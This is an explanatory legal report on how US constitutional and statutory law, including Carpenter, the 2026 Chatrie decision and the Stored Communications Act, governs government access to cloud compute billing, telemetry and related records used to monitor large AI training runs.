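# US legal protection of compute usage records from government access

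## What are compute usage records, and what legal demands can reach them?

Compute usage records show who used computing hardware, how much of it, when, where and at what price. Cloud providers, the companies that rent out computers over the internet, keep them to bill customers and to keep machines running. Governments are interested in these records because they would show who could be training the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and so few customers rent on that scale that records from a handful of companies would be enough to identify them. Few courts have ruled on compute usage records specifically, so lawyers have to reason by analogy from law that mostly grew out of disputes over phone, bank and email records.

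### What the records contain and who holds them

Five kinds of record matter here. The last, contents, falls outside the definition above, but the government may demand contents along with the other four, and the law treats contents differently.

| Kind | What it includes | Usual holders |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and account records | Customer's name and payment details; chip type, number, hours, region and price | Cloud provider; the AI company, as customer |
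| Usage telemetry | Detailed technical logs of a customer's jobs: chip utilization, network traffic, power draw | Cloud provider; the AI company; landlord and electricity utility (power only) |
| Chip location data | Where a particular chip is, or where its seller shipped it | Chipmaker or reseller; the chip's owner |
| Training-run reports | A statement to a government that a company is training or has trained a model | The company that files the report; the agency that receives it |
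| Contents | Code, training data, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), prompts and outputs | The AI company; the cloud provider's machines, often in encrypted form |

The landlord in the table is a company that owns a data center building and leases space and power to the owner of the chips. Some AI companies own both the chips and the building, so they hold most of these records about their own work.

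Billing records contain more than charges. *Create your Cost and Usage Report*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists columns for the account that used a resource, the resource's identifier, the region, the start time and the cost. Google's "Service Data" category includes account details, payments, configuration settings and technical details of usage, but excludes the customer's own data.

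Compute providers record how customers use their hardware, but they do not typically inspect or keep customers' code, training data or the settings of a training run. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. They found that providers already log hardware configurations and hours for billing, and power use and traffic between machines for maintenance. Some also log how hard each chip is working. Customers can fake a name or an address, but they have little or no way to alter the record of which hardware they rented and for how long.

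Encryption reinforces that last limit. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys. All three also sell "confidential computing", in which the chip processes data inside an isolated area that even the provider's staff cannot access. A demand served on the provider for a customer's contents may therefore produce only encrypted data, though the provider can still read the customer's bill.

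Telemetry also reveals a good deal about a workload without exposing its contents. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine standard counters on Nvidia chips once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, and trained a classifier that distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Earlier classifiers had reached about 95% on cleaner data, and Heim and colleagues had warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier still wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training work in their tests. On the hardest unfamiliar workloads, including training disguised as something else, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. That may be good enough to start an inquiry, but it seems weak as proof of what a particular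 customer did.

Location data comes from sales and shipping paperwork and from location verification, which is a technical or physical check that a chip is at the location its owner reported or its export license lists. Cloud bills give the region where the work ran, but no more specific location.

### A worked example

Suppose a company rents 32,768 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations (single additions or multiplications) per second, and the company's software keeps the chips at 40% of that peak on average.

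32,768 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = about 70.8 million chip-hours

70.8 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations × 0.40 = about 1.02 × 10^26 operations

Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate a theoretical compute budget. It is the speed of the hardware multiplied by the time the customer had it and an assumed utilization rate. The invoice lists the chip type, count and hours, and the manufacturer's specifications give the speed, so anyone with the invoice can estimate the size of the training run without seeing any code.

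The total is just above 10^26 operations, the level at which Executive Order 14110, issued by President Biden in October 2023, required developers to report a training run to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remains a useful marker. The invoice alone cannot establish whether the company crossed it, because the invoice does not record utilization. The same rental would yield at most 2.55 × 10^26 operations, at 100% utilization, and about 0.89 × 10^26 at 35%. The company crosses the threshold only if its chips average more than about 39%, and an investigator would need telemetry to determine whether they did. The invoice also does not show whether the company ran one large job or twenty small ones.

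Chip speed matters as much. Heim and colleagues estimated that performing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 34% utilization. That implies a chip speed of roughly 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second, well below the round number used here. Two analysts with the same invoice could differ by more than a third in their estimates of the run's size if they assumed different hardware speeds.

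A customer can also divide the work between providers. If the company rents 16,384 chips from each of two providers, each invoice supports an estimate of only 5.1 × 10^25 operations, and only the company holds both invoices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists splitting work across providers or countries as a weakness of monitoring through the cloud.

The landlord and the electricity utility would also notice this customer. Servers of this type usually hold eight chips, so the customer would be renting 4,096 servers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that an eight-chip H100 server drew a peak of 8.4 kilowatts during training in one experiment. At that rate, the servers would draw about 34 megawatts, not counting cooling.

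The size of that load reveals little about its purpose, and an ordinary power bill is at best a rough proxy for computing. More frequent readings could reveal more, because training alternates about once a second between heavy calculation and a pause while the chips exchange results, and the building's power draw rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter sampling at least twice a second could identify at least 96% of training runs whose operator made no effort to hide them, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Its power traces were simulated, not recorded at a working data center. Utility billing meters usually log energy over many minutes at a time, so a utility's existing records would show the 34 megawatts but not these fluctuations.

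### Forms of legal demand

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution and the Stored Communications Act (SCA) determine what the government must do to get any of these records. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A search is a government intrusion on property or on a reasonable expectation of privacy, and it normally requires a warrant when the government is looking for evidence of crime. Congress cannot reduce this protection but can add to it, as it did in 1986 with the SCA, which limits when communication and cloud providers may or must give customer data to the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022), Congress wanted to protect stored communications that the Fourth Amendment might not reach, because under the third-party doctrine a person generally has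 no Fourth Amendment protection in information voluntarily given to someone else.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant for a suspect's phone-location records, even though investigators had obtained them with a court order of a kind the SCA allowed. Investigators must follow the statute, but doing so does not always satisfy the Fourth Amendment.

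The demands themselves run from those that ask almost nothing of the government to those that ask a great deal.

Voluntary disclosure requires the least from the government. An official can ask a company for records and, if it agrees, receive them without having to justify the request to anyone. However, the SCA prohibits cloud providers that serve the public from volunteering a customer's records to the government, with some exceptions for cases such as emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department's position is that this prohibition does not cover aggregate data that identifies no particular customer. A provider's total chip-hours for the quarter might qualify. The argument is weaker for very large rentals, because a total for 32,768-chip clusters may describe a single customer. Landlords and utilities do not ordinarily offer the services the SCA covers,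 so it would not stop them from handing over their own power readings.

A reporting rule requires everyone it covers to file reports, without individual requests. The agency that issues it needs authority from a statute, but it doesn't need to suspect any particular company. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, proposed such a rule for cloud providers with foreign customers. As Lu describes it, a provider would have had to report that a foreign customer was training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, along with the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. Most of this information is in account records, but Lu points out that a provider might have to look at contents to judge the model's capabilities.

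Subpoenas order the recipient to produce records. An agency official can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge's prior approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations* (2012) cites a Justice Department count of about 335 statutory powers to issue them. If the recipient objects, the agency has to persuade a court that the records are relevant to an investigation the law authorizes and that the request is neither too broad nor too burdensome, a much lower standard than for a warrant, as Just Security's *No Warrant, No Problem* explains. The digital-rights group EFF points out that a company need not comply until a court orders it to. But the Congressional Research Service adds that refusal can count against a company seeking a license or permit in the same matter, so a chipmaker that depends on export licenses might hesitate to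 refuse.

A grand jury subpoena is used in criminal investigations. The grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges, formally seeks the records, but in practice a federal prosecutor directs the process. The recipient can ask a judge to cancel the subpoena, but the judge will enforce it unless there is no reasonable possibility that the records are relevant to the subject of the investigation.

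With either type of subpoena, the government can get only a short list of customer records from a cloud provider unless it takes further steps. Section 2703 of the SCA, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, lists these basic subscriber records as name, address, session times, length and type of service, network address and means of payment. The list does not explicitly mention the number of chips or their utilization.

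A judge issues a section 2703(d) order after the government offers "specific and articulable facts" giving reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. Because the investigation must be criminal, an agency that only wants to know how much computing a company has bought, for policy or licensing purposes, cannot meet the test.

A warrant has the strictest requirements of these legal demands. The U.S. Supreme Court restated those requirements in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone-location data that Google held. A neutral magistrate must find probable cause, which means good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe with particularity what officers may search. For the company in the example, an investigator would need facts pointing to an offense. The size of the rental alone would not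 be enough, because renting 32,768 chips is not a crime.

### The holder's rights and the customer's rights

Most compute usage records describe one company but are held by another, and each company has its own grounds for objecting to a government demand. A provider can resist a subpoena as irrelevant or too broad, and the U.S. Code lets it ask a judge to narrow a 2703(d) order that is unusually voluminous or unduly burdensome. Lu argues that a provider could also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech if the government tried to make it write software to decrypt customers' data. These objections concern the provider's own burdens and freedom, while the customer's objection concerns privacy. A customer can have a privacy claim even when another company holds the data. In *Chatrie*, the phone's user objected and won on whether a search had taken place, though the U.S. Supreme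 Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Customers can object only to demands they know about. The government need not notify a customer when it obtains records under section 2703, and under a companion section it can ask a court to forbid the provider to tell anyone. Providers also have less reason to fight a demand than the people whose records they hold. Just Security recounts that hours after a Philadelphia man emailed a prosecutor about an asylum case, Google told him that the Department of Homeland Security had subpoenaed his session times, network addresses and list of services. Because of that notice, he could challenge the subpoena in court, and the department withdrew it before the judge could rule.

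If an AI company runs its own data center, a subpoena for its internal usage logs has to go to the company itself. The company therefore learns of the demand on the day it arrives and can contest it in its own name.

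## Does the Fourth Amendment protect a cloud customer's billing and usage records?

A cloud customer probably has no Fourth Amendment protection for billing records held by the provider, but almost certainly has it for the contents of their data. Protection for usage telemetry is less certain. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on any of these records, so the answer must be inferred from four of its cases, which concern bank accounts, dialed telephone numbers and phone locations. The latest, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), narrowed the third-party doctrine but did not overrule the two decisions that created it.

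### Bank records and dialed numbers

Whether a government demand counts as a search usually depends on a test from *Katz v. United States* (1967), a wiretapping case. The person must have tried to keep something private, and society must be prepared to regard their expectation of privacy as reasonable. If the demand is not a search under this test, the customer has no Fourth Amendment objection to it, however weak the government's reasons.

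In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the checks and deposit slips that Treasury agents had subpoenaed from his banks. The Court reasoned that he had given the information to the banks voluntarily and their employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, so he had taken the risk that they would pass it on. It also regarded the documents as the banks' business records, not the depositor's private papers.

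Three years later, in *Smith v. Maryland*, the Court applied the same reasoning to dialed telephone numbers. A robbery victim had begun to receive threatening calls, and the police, without a warrant, asked the phone company to record the numbers a suspect dialed from home. The Court held that they didn't need a warrant, because callers know they are giving the numbers to the company. It pointed out that subscribers see their long-distance calls listed on their monthly bills.

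A cloud invoice has much in common with both. The provider writes it for its own purposes, its billing staff can read it, and the customer receives a copy every month.

### Carpenter and the two tests

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators obtained the cell-site records of a suspect in a string of Radio Shack robberies. Cell-site records show which part of a phone network a phone connects to, and therefore roughly where its owner is. The suspect's records logged his location about 101 times a day, each time to an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held 5–4 that obtaining seven days of these records was a search.

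The government had argued that *Miller* and *Smith* settled the matter. The majority gave two reasons for treating phone location records differently, and both became tests in *Chatrie*. The first was how much the records reveal. A log of someone's movements can expose family ties, politics, religion and medical care far more than a list of dialed numbers can. The second was whether the person truly shared the information. People can hardly live without a phone, and a phone produces location records without its owner doing anything, so the majority did not think Carpenter had meaningfully shared his movements with the phone company.

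The *Carpenter* majority called its decision narrow. It left *Smith* and *Miller* undisturbed and declined to address other business records that might incidentally reveal location, in a passage quoted in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* (Solove, 2026). Lower courts therefore kept applying the third-party doctrine to most commercial records.

### What the Court decided in *Chatrie*

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were inside a marked area at a certain time. The warrant covered a 150-meter radius. Google searched the records of its Location History service and gave the police anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

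On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote the opinion for a five-justice majority, so its reasoning binds lower courts. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but relied on property law. Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented.

The majority found Location History more revealing than the cell-site records in *Carpenter*. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. The police could also search anyone's past locations without first choosing a suspect. The majority also considered Location History more the user's own than cell-site records, a point that hardly figured in *Carpenter*. Users consulted and even edited their Location History as a kind of journal, while most people don't know cell-site records exist.

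To show that users had shared their data with Google, the government relied mainly on the fact that they had to turn Location History on. Only about a third of Google's account holders had done so, which in the government's view made the service optional. The majority answered that Google prompted people repeatedly, warned some of them that their devices would not work correctly otherwise, and did not explain in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location. The majority also refused to make protection depend on how many people had adopted a feature, because nobody could then know in advance which features qualified. Almost everything on a smartphone requires users to opt in, and the majority held that ordinary phone use does not amount to sharing private information with a company.

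The government also argued that obtaining only two hours of data was not a search. *Carpenter* had left open whether this could be true of periods shorter than seven days. The majority refused to recognize an exception for short periods because even one trip can be private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer, and because the police can pick the two hours that interest them from a database that covers everything. *Katz* itself had involved only 18 minutes of recordings.

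The Court left the appeals court to decide whether each of the warrant's three steps was valid. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps failed because officers, not a judge, chose whose data to pursue. The Court also left open whether prosecutors may use the evidence even if the warrant was invalid, under the good-faith exception, which admits evidence that officers obtained by reasonably relying on a defective warrant.

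Commentators disagree about how far the ruling extends. Its formal holding covers phone-location information, but Solove considers the case the most important Fourth Amendment decision of the century and thinks large parts of *Smith* and *Miller* are probably either no longer valid or limited to their own facts. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) is more restrained but also says the ruling casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information. The majority did not go that far. It repeated *Carpenter*'s contrast between location records and the "limited types" of information in *Smith* and *Miller*, which makes sense only if those cases still apply to some information.

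### The invoice

An investigator could use the invoice in the earlier example to estimate the largest training run the company could have carried out, which a competitor would very much want to know. But the invoice isn't very revealing by the standard of *Carpenter*, because it doesn't expose anyone's family, faith or health, and the region it lists is the location of machines rather than a person.

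The sharing test goes against the customer even more clearly, because the customer wants the provider to count the chip-hours that they have agreed will set the price. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) welcome the decision and read it broadly. They treat the question as whether the data was shared so that the company itself could use it. Billing data plainly was, so even on a reading that favors privacy, the invoice looks like the deposit slips in *Miller*.

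The Court's refusal to allow a grace period doesn't help this customer either, because it applies only to data that is already protected, which stays protected even in small amounts.

The quantity of records could also matter. Solove reads *Chatrie* to mean that the type of data, the method of gathering it, or the amount is enough on its own to make government access a search. Several years of invoices from every provider a company has used would form a history of its research program. They would make a stronger case for protection than one invoice would, although the Court was worried about an "exhaustive chronicle" of a person's life.

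### Usage telemetry

Telemetry reveals more than the bill, since software like the classifier described earlier can often use it to identify AI training. A longer series of readings might also show when a company started a training run, when the run failed and how soon the company tried again.

Some precedent supports protecting readings of this kind. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they pointed a thermal imager at a house, even though the device detected only heat. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that a city utility conducted a search by recording homes' electricity use every 15 minutes, because the pattern could show what people were doing inside. It found the search reasonable, partly because the city wanted the data to run its grid,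 not to prosecute anyone. Both cases involved homes, which the Fourth Amendment protects most strongly. The government also took the readings itself in both cases, whereas an investigator seeking telemetry would ask the provider for readings it already has.

Telemetry resembles the cell-site records in *Carpenter* in how it is shared with the provider. The provider's machines generate it automatically, the provider keeps it for maintenance, and the customer may never look at it. The Court protected cell-site records even though phone companies kept them for their own business purposes, so the government can't defeat a Fourth Amendment claim to telemetry simply by calling it a business record.

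The analogy is weaker when the customer is a large company. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both rested on the premise that ordinary people can't realistically do without a phone and don't know what it records. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the rental in the example would cost over $140 million. A company spending that much has lawyers who read the contract, and it could ask what the provider logs or buy its own chips. A court could reasonably conclude that such a customer knew about the monitoring and accepted it. A student who rents one chip for a weekend has less choice, but the telemetry from that rental would reveal much less about AI development.

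A court applying current law would probably not protect telemetry, but that prediction becomes less certain as the data gets more detailed. A month's total power draw is similar to a utility bill, while second-by-second readings for each job begin to reveal what the customer's code is doing.

### Contents

The leading case on contents is *United States v. Warshak* (2010), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 of businessman Steven Warshak's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment, and that the SCA was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed the government to obtain such emails without a warrant.

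The court distinguished *Miller* on two grounds. Bank records were simple business records, while emails could contain confidential communications of any kind. The depositor in *Miller* had also given the bank information for the bank to use, whereas Warshak's provider only carried messages meant for someone else. The same distinction works for cloud computing. A provider needs to know how many chips a customer is using, but it stores model weights for the customer's benefit and doesn't need to know what they are.

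*Warshak* binds courts only in the Sixth Circuit, but *Chatrie* strengthens it considerably. The majority in *Chatrie* gave emails, documents and photographs as examples of material that people reasonably regard as their own even when it is stored on Google's servers. The case was not about emails, so this point is not strictly part of the holding. Still, a lower court that let officials take a customer's code or prompts without a warrant would struggle to reconcile its decision with that passage.

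Lu made much the same distinction in fall 2025, before *Chatrie*. Lu argued that records of compute purchased, usage logs and details of the hardware assigned to a customer would probably fall outside the Fourth Amendment because providers use them for routine business, but that encrypted contents would remain protected. For the records, Lu relied on *Smith* and on later rulings that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their internet addresses or in the "to" and "from" lines of their emails.

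For the second half, Lu relies partly on encryption as a sign that the customer meant to keep others out, like a lock on a briefcase. Some lower courts have compared encrypted files to closed containers. The law professor Orin Kerr disagreed in 2001, arguing that encryption is closer to writing in a foreign language, which had never created Fourth Amendment rights. Critics replied that anyone can learn a language, while only someone with the key can read an encrypted file. The dispute may matter less than it seems to, because the protection in *Warshak* did not depend on encryption. A customer who stores training data unencrypted therefore still has a good claim to that protection.

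The boundary between metrics and contents is less clear in practice. Customers can label the resources they rent, and those labels can appear in the bill. If a company names a storage folder after an unannounced product, a usage report will contain a small piece of what Lu would call contents. Telemetry is a larger problem, because Lu treats usage logs as unprotected without distinguishing a monthly total from a reading taken every second.

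### The argument for protecting more

A customer who wanted to extend *Chatrie* to usage records would begin with the passage about material a user views "as his own." Companies consult usage reports to control their spending and plan their work, much as Google's users consulted Location History to remember where they had been. AWS also lets customers choose what the reports contain. *Chatrie v. United States: What Defense Counsel Need to Know*, a practice advisory from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (2026), whose lawyers litigated the case, suggests that the ruling opens new arguments even about banking records. If a court accepted those arguments, it could hardly give cloud bills less protection than banking records.

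Location History was personal because it recorded the user's own movements, not because the user could consult it, whereas an invoice states what one company owes another.

Justice Gorsuch's approach may offer customers more protection. He would ask whether the data is among the person's "papers" or "effects," the Fourth Amendment's terms, and whether the government searched it. He concluded that Location History was Chatrie's property because Google, in its terms, called it the user's information, let him review, edit, export and delete it, and promised to guard it against unauthorized access. Laws in Virginia and many other states also treat computer data as property. In his view, the data remained Chatrie's even though Google held it, just as a car still belongs to its owner when a valet has the keys.

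Applied to a typical cloud account, those rights divide the records in an interesting way.

| Right | Location History in *Chatrie* | Provider's billing record | Logs in storage the customer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Export | Yes | Yes, as a copy | Yes |
| Delete | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exclude others | Yes, through Google's promise | Weak; the provider uses it for its own business | Yes, especially if the customer holds the encryption keys |

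The last column covers the logs that a company's own software writes during training, such as chip utilization and error rates. These logs can contain the same numbers as the provider's telemetry, but under Justice Gorsuch's test, the company would have a strong property claim to its own log and a weak one to the provider's. The majority's approach might lead to the same result, since a log that a customer writes and stores is much like any other document. The company's files would be protected, but an investigator could often get similar information from the provider.

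A customer might try to use a statute to strengthen the claim to billing records. In his dissent in *Carpenter*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that a federal law limiting what phone companies could do with customers' location data might give those customers a property interest in it. The SCA's ban on voluntarily giving customer records to the government could support a similar argument. But no other justice joined that dissent, and the customer still couldn't edit or delete the provider's billing records.

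Only one justice decided *Chatrie* on property grounds, but the majority said that property law often informs which expectations of privacy are reasonable. A company challenging a demand therefore has good reason to argue both property and privacy. Justice Gorsuch has complained that litigants often lose the property argument by forgetting to raise it.

Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, took the other side in *Chatrie*, arguing that the police had probably not searched Chatrie's papers. Justice Alito raised his own property objection, reasoning that Google had given the police a spreadsheet of facts about where people had been, not the Location History files used to produce it, and that nobody owns a historical fact. He argued that if Chatrie had written a memoir, the police could still have asked the proofreader whether it placed him at the credit union.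 On that reasoning, an agency could ask a provider how many chips a customer rented in March without searching anything of the customer's, even if the customer owned the underlying log.

His other objection is about the doctrine's limits. Bank and card records can show which doctors people visit and which causes they support, and few people can live without a bank account, yet *Miller* leaves those records unprotected. He asked whether the police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. In his view, the third-party doctrine still clearly covers all of these, and the holding about phone locations does not appear to change that.

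This is a fair criticism of the majority, which never explains why bank records should remain unprotected. But it does little to help a cloud customer protect invoices. Bank records are much easier to call intimate than a bill for computer chips, so if courts ever resolve the inconsistency in favor of privacy, invoices would probably be among the last records to benefit.

### Cryptocurrency accounts and a Walmart purchase

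Three appeals court rulings involve records that look more like a cloud account than anything the Supreme Court has considered.

In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), federal agents used the public Bitcoin ledger to trace payments to a child sexual abuse website. They then served a grand jury subpoena on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, for information on the customers who had sent the payments. The Fifth Circuit held that Gratkowski, one of those customers, had no reasonable expectation of privacy in Coinbase's records. It reasoned that the records resembled the bank records in *Miller* and held limited information, and that Bitcoin, unlike phones, was not a pervasive part of daily life. It also noted that he had chosen to use an exchange when he could have made the payments without one. A company that rents chips instead of buying them makes a similar choice.

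*Harper v. O'Donnell* began after the Internal Revenue Service used a summons to get Coinbase's records on more than 14,000 customers, none of them named in advance. James Harper, one of those customers, sued, and the First Circuit rejected both his privacy claim and his claim that the records were his property. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Harper asked the Supreme Court to use the case to reform the third-party doctrine for the digital age, but the Court declined without explanation to hear it. That refusal is not an endorsement of the First Circuit's ruling, but *Harper* is the nearest precedent for a demand that a cloud provider identify every customer who rented more than a certain number of chips.

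The Sixth Circuit, which had protected Warshak's emails, declined to protect shopping records in *United States v. Whipple* (2024), according to Justia's summary. Police investigating a robbery had subpoenaed Walmart for the suspect's subscriber information and records of a specific purchase he had made. The court found that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in this information because he had actively and voluntarily given it to Walmart, and no device had disclosed it automatically.

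All three rulings came before June 2026, and *Chatrie* undermines part of their reasoning. The courts in *Gratkowski* and *Whipple* gave weight to the customer's role in creating the record. The majority in *Chatrie* refused to give the same weight to a user's turning on a phone feature. A defendant like Whipple who bought something through a phone app could now argue that shopping is an ordinary use of a phone.

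Though narrowed, the three rulings are probably still enough to decide a case about invoices. Each concerned a transaction in which the company was a party and needed the information to do its part. None of the records tracked a person's movements. A judge could accept everything in *Chatrie* about affirmative acts and still conclude that the customer of an exchange, a shop or a cloud provider has shared the details of a purchase in the ordinary sense of the word.

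### Can a company claim this kind of privacy?

The customers who rent chips by the thousand are companies, whereas the defendants in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* were individuals and the Court's reasoning was about people's lives.

Companies have Fourth Amendment rights. In *G.M. Leasing Corp. v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that tax agents violated them by entering a company's office without a warrant and taking its records. But the Court had already said in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals, and it has never withdrawn that statement. In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), it held that a company has no "personal privacy" under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. That ruling interpreted a statute, not the Constitution, but it suggests that a court might be skeptical of a company that relied on the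 language of *Carpenter*.

A company's real interest is in commercial secrecy, and Dow lost the most relevant case, *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). The Environmental Protection Agency had hired an aerial photographer to take detailed pictures of a Dow chemical plant. Dow had spent heavily on security and argued that trade secret law would have barred a competitor from taking them. The Court held, five to four, that the agency had not conducted a search, and it considered the law governing competitors irrelevant, though it accepted that Dow had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its buildings.

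An AI company could apply that last point to its code and weights, which nobody can see from outside, but it would be harder to apply to the size of a rental that the provider's sales staff negotiated. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit let the Heidi Group, a Texas nonprofit, pursue a claim that a state investigator had searched its Dropbox files through a former employee who still had access. Organizations can therefore assert rights in the contents they store online, at least in that circuit.

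Justice Gorsuch's approach could suit companies better than the majority's test, which is built around personal matters such as family and religion. Companies have papers and effects, and one of the historical studies he cites found that "effects" included commercial goods. If the Court moved toward his view, a company's own logs would be easier to protect, but the provider's invoices would still belong to the provider.

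Individual employees might have claims that their employer lacks. Session logs can record which engineer signed in, at what time and from which internet address. If investigators used these logs to track someone between home and office, the facts would be much closer to *Chatrie* than to *Miller*. Existing rulings on internet addresses weigh against such claims, and courts would have to decide whether those rulings are still good law.

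### How lower courts may apply *Chatrie*

Early disputes have mostly concerned location data. Cushing (2026), in *Another Federal Judge Says Cell Tower Dumps Are Unconstitutional*, reports that a federal judge in Mississippi upheld the rejection of warrants for lists of every phone connected to particular towers because the warrants were not specific enough. The case gives little guidance on account records, where the question is whether the government needs a warrant at all.

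Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, expects lower courts to narrow the *Chatrie* ruling. Judges usually decide these questions when a defendant asks them to exclude evidence, after the search has turned up signs of a crime. They consider only that defendant's privacy, not that of the other people whose data the police examined. Google had apparently been stricter than the judges. Lopez notes that it objected to 3,000 geofence warrants that judges had signed, and that the police did not pursue 2,500 of them.

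The good-faith exception reduces the practical value of winning a Fourth Amendment claim. Carpenter's conviction and 116-year sentence stood despite his victory in the Supreme Court, and Lopez expects Chatrie's conviction to stand too. The same could happen to the first cloud customer who persuades a court to protect telemetry, because investigators would argue that they had reasonably relied on existing law. Excluding evidence also helps only someone whom the government prosecutes. If an agency obtained a company's usage records to guide policy or a licensing decision, there would be no trial at which to exclude them. The company would need to learn of the demand and go to court before the provider complied.

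## What must the government show under the Stored Communications Act?

The Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect a cloud customer's billing records, so the customer has to rely mostly on the Stored Communications Act (SCA). Under the SCA, an agency needs only a subpoena to get a customer's name, payment details and session times from a cloud provider. It needs a section 2703(d) order or a warrant for most other usage records and, in practice, a warrant for contents. The SCA protects the customers of only some companies, and it appears to let civil regulators get little more than a customer's identity.

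### Which companies the statute covers

The SCA applies to two types of provider, and a company can be both. *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) describes an electronic communication service as one that lets users send or receive electronic communications, as an email service does. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title defines a remote computing service as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system.

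Renting out chips appears to fit the definition of a remote computing service, because the customer sends code and data over the internet and the provider's machines process them. The government could object that some providers merely lease equipment. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer gets whole servers and installs all of its own software, so it might seem to be doing the processing itself. But the definition doesn't depend on who writes the software, and the provider still powers, connects and repairs the machines. Pell and Salgado (2026) also treat the data that a company uploads to a cloud instance (a rented computer) as contents under the SCA, which makes sense only if the rental is a covered service. However, *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, their paper, proposes that Congress define "processing services," which suggests that the current wording leaves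 room for argument.

The requirement that a remote computing service be provided "to the public" could be harder to meet. Suppose a provider builds a cluster of 32,768 chips for one AI company under a long contract. The government might argue that the service isn't public because nobody else could have rented the cluster. The customer would answer that the provider sells computing to anyone who can pay, and that "public" describes the business rather than the particular machines, just as a hotel is open to the public even when one guest has booked every room. That argument is strong for a large cloud provider but weaker for a company set up to serve a single AI developer. If such a company is neither a remote computing service nor an electronic communication service, the SCA doesn't restrict access to its records.

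The SCA doesn't protect an AI company's internal logs of training models on its own chips, because the company isn't offering that computing to the public. A developer that moves from rented chips to its own therefore loses the statute's protection for its usage records, although an agency would then have to demand them from the developer directly. An AI company may still be a covered provider when it runs a chatbot, because the chatbot's users are its customers.

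The Stored Communications Act ordinarily does not cover data center landlords, because they supply space and power while the tenant's chips do the processing. A landlord that also sells internet connections, however, could qualify as an electronic communication service. Section 2703 protects records "pertaining to a subscriber to or customer of such service," and a tenant could argue that this includes every record about the tenant, even power readings. A court would more likely conclude that power readings concern the lease and not the internet service.

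### What a provider may not volunteer

Section 2702 limits what a provider can disclose voluntarily. A provider that serves the public may not knowingly give a customer's content to anyone, or a customer's records to a governmental entity, unless an exception applies. The U.S. Code defines a governmental entity as a department or agency of the United States, a state, or a political subdivision of a state. An official therefore can't avoid the rules on subpoenas and court orders just by finding a cooperative provider.

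The exceptions permit disclosure but don't require it. A provider can disclose records if the customer consents, or when necessary to run its service or protect its own rights or property. For example, it could report a customer who paid for chips with a stolen card. It can also disclose records to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

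A provider that suspected a customer of training a dangerous model would usually have trouble using the emergency exception. Until 2006 the exception for records required an "immediate danger." Congress removed the word "immediate," but the provider must still believe that disclosure can't wait, and a 90-day training run normally leaves investigators time to get an order. The exception would be easier to use if the provider had good reason to think the customer was about to attack a hospital's computers.

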